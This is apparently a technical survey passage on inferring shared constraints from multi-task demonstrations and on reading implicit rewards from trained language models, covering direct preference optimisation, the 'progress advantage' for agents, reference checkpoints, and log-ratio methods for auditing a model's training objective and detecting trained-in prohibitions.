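When an expert performs only one task, a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do fits the demonstrations perfectly. For example, if a courier's deliveries are all in the north of a city, they give no evidence about whether the southern streets are open. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) addresses this by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint, which has to allow any area that any expert enters. According to Yang and Sibai, the method trains one policy per task to maximise that task's known reward under the current constraint. It then adjusts the constraint to separate these policies' behaviour from the experts', adding up the differences over all tasks.

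An observer can also use several tasks to distinguish a limit from a fixed penalty. For each task whose cost is known, an exact observer can recover the product of that task's multiplier and the shared side cost. If this product is the same in every task, the expert faces a fixed penalty. If it grows with the gain from breaking the rule while the total side cost stays the same, the expert has a limit. In the factory example, raising the profit from 2 to 4 would raise the product from 0.90 to 2.90 under a permit but leave it at 0.90 under a tax.

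Observing more tasks doesn't remove the ambiguity due to shaping if the tasks share a transition law and discount factor. Adding a shaping term to the side cost changes every policy's total side cost from a given start by the same amount, so changing the limit by that amount cancels the effect in every task. Hard constraints have a similar problem. Qadri and colleagues show that many tasks with the same dynamics still reveal only the backward reachable tube, not the failure set.

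### When the objectives are unknown

An observer who knows neither the cost nor the constraint cannot infer anything about the constraint from one policy, because some cost would make that policy optimal without any limit. The observer can still infer something about the limits by assuming that every demonstrator obeyed the same ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists a method by Lindner and colleagues that uses linear programming, which suits this problem because the expected side cost is linear in the occupancy measure. If two occupancy measures are within a limit, so is every weighted average of them, whatever the side cost is and whatever the demonstrators wanted.

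Suppose one driver spends 20% of the time near a school and 60% near a hospital, and another spends 60% near the school and 20% near the hospital. The unknown limits apply only to these two shares. A new driver who spends 40% near each is certain to comply, because this is the average of two compliant drivers. A driver who spends 50% near each might not, because there could be a limit of 80% on the two together. In general, only weighted averages of the demonstrations are guaranteed to be safe, because for any other behaviour there is a linear limit that all the demonstrators obey and the new driver breaks.

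This makes the guarantee very cautious. It doesn't cover a driver who spends 10% of the time near each place, unless we also assume that less time there is never a violation. It also identifies only what is safe, without locating the limits. To locate one, the observer needs to know that an expert wanted to go further and didn't, which requires some knowledge of the expert's objective.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer objectives and hard constraints, rather than budgets, from a mixture of demonstrations by people who want different things. Their algorithm estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type of person and updates each type's preferences using the trajectories that type probably produced. It then adds shared constraints with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's,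 which scores each unvisited state on everyone's demonstrations together. The algorithm repeats these steps.

The test used a 6-by-6 grid and 20 unlabelled trajectories, half from an agent that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks. Neither agent could enter water. The algorithm correctly marked the water cells as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells that neither agent happened to visit.

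Even the correct result depends on how much of the agents' behaviour the algorithm attributes to costs and how much to constraints. Each agent's cost had its own weight for water, so a strong dislike of water in both agents would explain the same 20 trajectories almost as well as a ban. Differences between the agents help only where their preferences differ. An agent that likes grass shows that the grass is open, even if the other agent never goes there. But if all the agents hate water, their behaviour can't show whether it is forbidden, however many agents there are.

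## Reading rewards from trained language models

If a language model's weights are public, we can look up the probability of any text, even one the model would almost never produce, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. We don't have to wait for the right situation to arise, as an observer must wait for evenings with a low tank to learn how often a driver stops for petrol. If the developer has also published the model from before reinforcement learning, we can look up the reference policy too. These probabilities have no sampling error, although Zhang notes that the software used for generation and the software used for training can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights.

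Researchers in this field use rewards, so r = −c and higher rewards are better. V(s) is still the soft value, measured as a cost.

### Whole answers

If we treat the prompt x as the state and the complete answer y as a single action, the formula for a single decision rearranges to

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

We get the first term by running the answer through both models and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. We can't calculate the second term, because the partition function Z(x) involves the rewards we are trying to find. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

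r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π(y₁|x)/π0(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x)/π0(y₂|x) ).

For example, suppose that β is 0.1 and that training made one answer to a prompt six times as probable and another a third as probable. The first answer's reward is then higher by 0.1 × log 18, or about 0.29. We can't compare answers to different prompts this way, so we can't tell from the two models whether a good poem has a higher reward than a good proof.

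In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation to build a training method called direct preference optimisation. Until then, developers had usually trained a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model on that reward. They fitted the reward model by assuming that the log-odds of people preferring one answer to another equal the difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues replaced that difference with the right-hand side of the last formula, which contains only the two policies, so they could fit the language model to the choices directly. The quantity β log(π/π0) is known as the model's *implicit reward*.

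The constant also cancels when there are more than two answers. Yamashita and colleagues use this to train on incomplete rankings. A program that passes the first two of three tests ranks above one that passes only the first, but neither is ranked against a program that passes only the third.

### Single tokens

If each token is an action, the state is the text so far, and the inversion formula becomes

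r(s,a) = β log( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) + V(s') − V(s).

Summing this over the tokens of an answer cancels every V except the first, since V is zero at the end. The total reward is β log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − V(x), which agrees with the previous formula because −V(x) = β log Z(x). This total is fixed up to a constant for each prompt, but it can be divided among the tokens in different ways.

Suppose a model solves a problem by choosing method A or B and then stating a result. The reference picks each method half the time and gets the right result 90% of the time with A and 10% with B. Training gives a reward of 2 for a right result and nothing for the choice of method. With β = 1, the optimal model has these log-ratios:

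| Answer | True rewards: method, result | Log-ratios: method, result | Total log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0, 2 | 0.48, 0.09 | 0.57 |
| A, wrong | 0, 0 | 0.48, −1.91 | −1.43 |
| B, right | 0, 2 | −0.94, 1.51 | 0.57 |
| B, wrong | 0, 0 | −0.94, −0.49 | −1.43 |

Each total is below the true one by 1.43, which is log Z for this prompt. Someone who read the log-ratios as token rewards would rank the complete answers correctly but would also conclude that the developer rewarded method A and penalised method B. That reading sets V to zero at every point in the text and gives the log-ratio cost again, which reproduces behaviour but predicts it poorly when circumstances change.

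Some training algorithms improve each token separately, using its advantage under the previous policy. Zhang shows that the resulting token probabilities multiply to the optimal answer probabilities only if the accumulated token normalisers are the same for every answer. If they differ, the answer-level formula gives the wrong reward even when training has worked perfectly.

### Agents that use tools

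A model that handles airline bookings queries a database and talks to customers. The text so far doesn't determine the database's output or the customer's reply, so the transitions are random. Each one adds a luck term to the summed log-ratio, which therefore no longer gives the total reward, even up to a constant.

Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use the log-ratio, which they call the *progress advantage*, as an estimate of the advantage. The two are equal under any transition law. The advantage is useful for judging an agent's decisions because it doesn't depend on how the database happened to respond afterwards. They also describe a single token's log-ratio as its reward when transitions are deterministic, but this is true only if V is zero everywhere.

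The experiments paired three public models, Gemma4-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, with their base versions, and a fourth, Olmo3-7B, with an intermediate checkpoint. In the first test, two of the models attempted each task eight times, and a scoring method chose one attempt. The tasks came from four benchmarks: BFCLv4 (calling tools over several turns), WebShop (online shopping), AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and the airline part of τ²-bench (customer service). The rival scores came from three trained reward models and three measures of the agent's confidence in its own text. The table gives average success rates.

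| How the attempt is chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best trained reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Best confidence measure | 31.4% | 55.8% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Progress advantage achieves about half of the possible improvement over random choice. Most of the gain comes from shopping and airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, a single attempt without randomness does at least as well.

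These figures are optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining the thousands of token scores in an attempt and reported the best one for each model and benchmark. One combination, for example, took the mean within each message and then the minimum over messages. With one fixed combination, progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods on average, though they chose that combination using the same results. The theory gives little guidance on which combination to use, since it covers the sum of the scores but not their minimum or maximum. The sum also tends to favour long attempts, because the expected log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence and so is never negative.

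The second test was to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. Oh and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it rates a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On airline tasks, progress advantage scored between 0.72 and 0.87 depending on the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge scored between 0.52 and 0.73. On retail tasks the judge was mostly better, scoring 0.66 to 0.90 against 0.66 to 0.72 for progress advantage. With a fixed combination, progress advantage ranked second to the judge overall. There were only 50 airline tasks, and Qwen3-14B solved six of them, so the 95% interval for that model runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

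In theory, the log-ratio should do worse on this test than on the first. The first test compares eight attempts at the same task, which share the same V(x), so it cancels. Predicting success means comparing attempts at different tasks, and the log-ratio leaves out how hard each task is, even though an agent can do everything well on a nearly impossible task and still fail.

Part of the predictive power also doesn't come from the reward. Oh and colleagues got an average score of 0.695 using the reference model's log-probabilities alone, again with the best of the 25 combinations, compared with 0.679 for the trained model alone and 0.732 for the log-ratio. The log-ratio has a clear advantage over plain probability because it doesn't penalise correct tool calls just for being rare strings in ordinary text.

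The third test was to find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Progress advantage picks the step with the lowest score. On the runs from a hand-designed system, it did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained for this task on 2,500 failures with labelled steps.

### The choice of reference checkpoint

The correct reference is the model that the KL penalty referred to during training, and developers rarely publish it. Most of the pairs above use the base model instead. Supervised fine-tuning often comes between the base model and reinforcement learning, and then

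log(π/π_base) = log(π/π_tuned) + log(π_tuned/π_base).

Only the first part is an advantage. The second reflects the examples that the developer had the model imitate, including their format and tone.

Oh and colleagues measured the effect of this error by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on two puzzle games, so that they knew the true reference. For each of 64 puzzles, they sampled 128 attempts and chose one by progress advantage. In Sokoban, where moves always work, they chose a successful attempt every time when they used the true reference. Using the base model as the reference improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Using the average of the base and final models' weights closed about 60% of the gap. In FrozenLake, where a move works 80% of the time, all three references helped about equally, and the choices were still far from perfect. We'd expect this if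 luck decides many of the attempts, since the log-ratio leaves luck out.

On airline tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, plain averaging mostly made the predictions worse, while a merging method designed to reduce interference between the two sets of weights usually improved them. Oh and colleagues conclude that the reference should be neither too far from the trained model nor too close to it. This is practical advice for getting a usable signal, but in theory only one reference is right, however close it is to the trained model.

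### Whether training reaches the optimum

All these formulas assume that the trained model is optimal for its KL-regularised objective. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can barely test this for public models, because developers seldom publish their training settings. Nor can outsiders detect a failure from the log-ratios alone, since every model with full support is optimal for some reward. So the progress advantage is always the advantage for some reward, but not necessarily the one the developer used.

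A developer who knows the reward r and β can check whether a trained model π is optimal. If it is, r − β log(π/π0) equals β log Z(x), so it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Zhang uses the variance of this difference across answers as a training loss, which is zero exactly when the model is optimal.

Typical settings suggest that models stop well short of the optimum. Oh and colleagues trained an agent for online shopping with a reward of 10 for success and a KL coefficient of 0.01. If transitions were deterministic, the optimal log-ratios of a success and a failure at the same task would differ by 1,000 under these settings. The training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of attempts, but the difference would still be in the hundreds. A model far from the optimum may still have moved in the right direction, so its log-ratios can rank attempts well without measuring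 how much better one is than another.

Many training algorithms use *clipping* instead of a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. Oh and colleagues argue that their result also covers these algorithms. They prove that if the ratio π/π0 stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for every state and action, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2.

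The proof doesn't support that conclusion. Clipping compares the model with the version that generated the latest batch of data, not with the original reference, and the changes compound over many batches. Twenty increases of 20% multiply a probability by about 38. A small KL divergence also doesn't imply the exponential formula. If the ratio did stay within the clipping limits, the best policy would give nearly all the better actions a ratio of 1 + ε and nearly all the worse ones 1 − ε. The log-ratio would then show which group an action belonged to, but not the size of its advantage. The evidence for progress advantage in models trained with clipping alone is therefore experimental.

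### How well implicit rewards generalise

A model trained on a limited set of preferences also has an implicit reward for answers unlike any in its training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit ones, which are a linear function of the model's internal representation of the whole answer. Both kinds used the same data, starting models and loss.

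In a small experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. This happened because the probabilities of all possible next tokens have a fixed total. If training makes an answer starting with "Yes" more likely, some of the added probability comes from "Certainly", so the implicit reward of an equivalent answer starting with that word falls. For one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens however long training lasts.

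With six models of one to eight billion parameters and realistic data, the differences were smaller but still substantial.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75% | 65% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 67% | 60% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97% | 97% |
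| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The implicit reward did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

They also ruled out one popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good answers and not just recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes that visit every point of a graph once). The implicit reward was 99% accurate on new graphs, but the same models never produced a correct cycle. A log-ratio can be large while both probabilities are tiny, so a model can have a strong implicit preference between answers that it would almost never give.

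These results matter more for inferring a developer's intentions than doubts about the algebra do. The log-ratio describes the trained policy exactly, but away from the training data it depends on how the network happened to generalise. These models learned from fixed pairs of answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning is scored on many wordings that it generates itself, so its log-ratios may depend less on wording.

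### Rewards from a single model

Often only one model is available. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose reading a reward from that model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities. They treat the logits as soft action values with the sign reversed and apply the inversion formula with a uniform reference. For a complete answer, the resulting reward is the answer's log-probability plus a constant that depends on the prompt.

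The logits don't supply the missing value function. Adding the same number to every logit at some point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training on next-token prediction can't determine that number. The number acts as a shaping potential, so the token rewards contain an arbitrary part that cancels only when we compare whole answers.

On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, Li and colleagues' method scored 70.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best other training-free method scored 64.6%. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, using its own log-probabilities as the reward, which raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. They describe these results as initial.

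This further training can't teach the model new preferences. If the original model π̂ is the reference and α is the weight on its log-probability, the optimal policy is proportional to π̂ raised to the power 1 + α/β. This policy ranks the answers to each prompt in the same order as π̂ but shifts probability towards the most likely ones. That helps when the most likely answer is right more often than a random sample, but it also reinforces the model's existing biases, as Li and colleagues warn.

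The assumption of a uniform reference policy is the weak point, because common text then gets a high reward whether or not it is valuable. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that using log-probability as a reward biases open-ended writing towards trivial text. It corrects this bias by comparing a specialist model with a generalist one, which restores a more realistic reference policy.

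### Auditing a model's objective

Auditors may be able to collect a model's answers but not look up their probabilities. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a reward from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the model before training. They fit the reward so that the trained model's answer tends to score higher.

This procedure estimates the implicit reward. If we see the two answers without knowing which model wrote which, then by Bayes' rule the log-odds that the trained model wrote the first are the log-ratio of the first answer minus that of the second. Bou and colleagues' model of preferences has the same form, so with enough data and a flexible enough reward, their method would recover log(π/π0) up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. However, they restrict the reward to a linear function of fixed text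 features, and they use a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one.

The researchers tested this on models they had trained to avoid toxic language, so they knew the true reward. The inferred reward scored the trained model's answer above the original model's 75% of the time for a model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion. On a helpfulness task, both figures were about 73%. Even the exact log-ratio would sometimes rank the answers wrongly, because the trained and original models often write similar text.

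A stronger test was to train the original model again on the inferred reward. With the reward inferred after the first of five batches of data, the model produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but useless. With the rewards from later batches, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. A reward can therefore distinguish existing answers fairly well and still fail when a model optimises it.

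Bou and colleagues also report that the range of plausible rewards narrowed with each batch, and treat this as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, because the range also narrows when the true reward isn't a linear function of the chosen features. The audit was most useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, uncertainty about the reward separated the affected answers from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing scores 0.5. A toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58.

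An earlier audit, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), also fits a linear reward, but its loss penalises mistakes more heavily when a toxic answer outscores a non-toxic one. An auditor who uses that loss already assumes that the model was trained against toxicity. The method can show how well such a reward fits the model, but it is less suited to discovering an unknown objective.

### Signs of a trained-in prohibition

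Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has been trained not to give instructions for picking locks. The reference model gives one such answer probability 10⁻⁸, and the trained model gives it 10⁻¹⁵. Neither model would produce the answer in a sample of realistic size, but the auditor can still compute the log-ratio, which is about −16 and means that training has made the answer ten million times less likely.

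That is not yet evidence of a prohibition, because an answer also becomes less likely when training rewards other answers. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, correct answers earn 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. Then Z is 221, and every wrong answer has a log-ratio of −5.4 although nothing penalises it. A penalty of 1 on one of the wrong answers would lower its log-ratio to about −15.4. So the auditor should compare the suspect answer with harmless, unrewarded answers to the same prompt. Even preferred answers can have negative log-ratios in practice. Razin and colleagues mention earlier work on preference training that lowers the implicit reward of the answers people chose.

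The size of the log-ratio can also be used to check the auditor's assumptions. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, no optimal log-ratio can be below −R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is −10. The lock-picking answer's log-ratio is below this limit, so either the auditor has the wrong reward range, temperature or reference, or the trained model isn't optimal.

A standard language model gives every token a positive probability, so the penalty inferred from a log-ratio is always finite and cannot show that a prohibition is absolute. The log-ratio of one answer also gives little information about other wordings. Training might suppress one set of instructions but leave a paraphrase or translation as likely as before, or make it more likely, so the auditor has to test many versions.

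A log-ratio near zero doesn't rule out a prohibition. If the developer taught the model to refuse during supervised fine-tuning, and the auditor uses the fine-tuned model as the reference, the two models will refuse equally often. Comparing the trained model with the base model would reveal the change, but wouldn't show whether the model learned to refuse from a penalty or by imitating examples.
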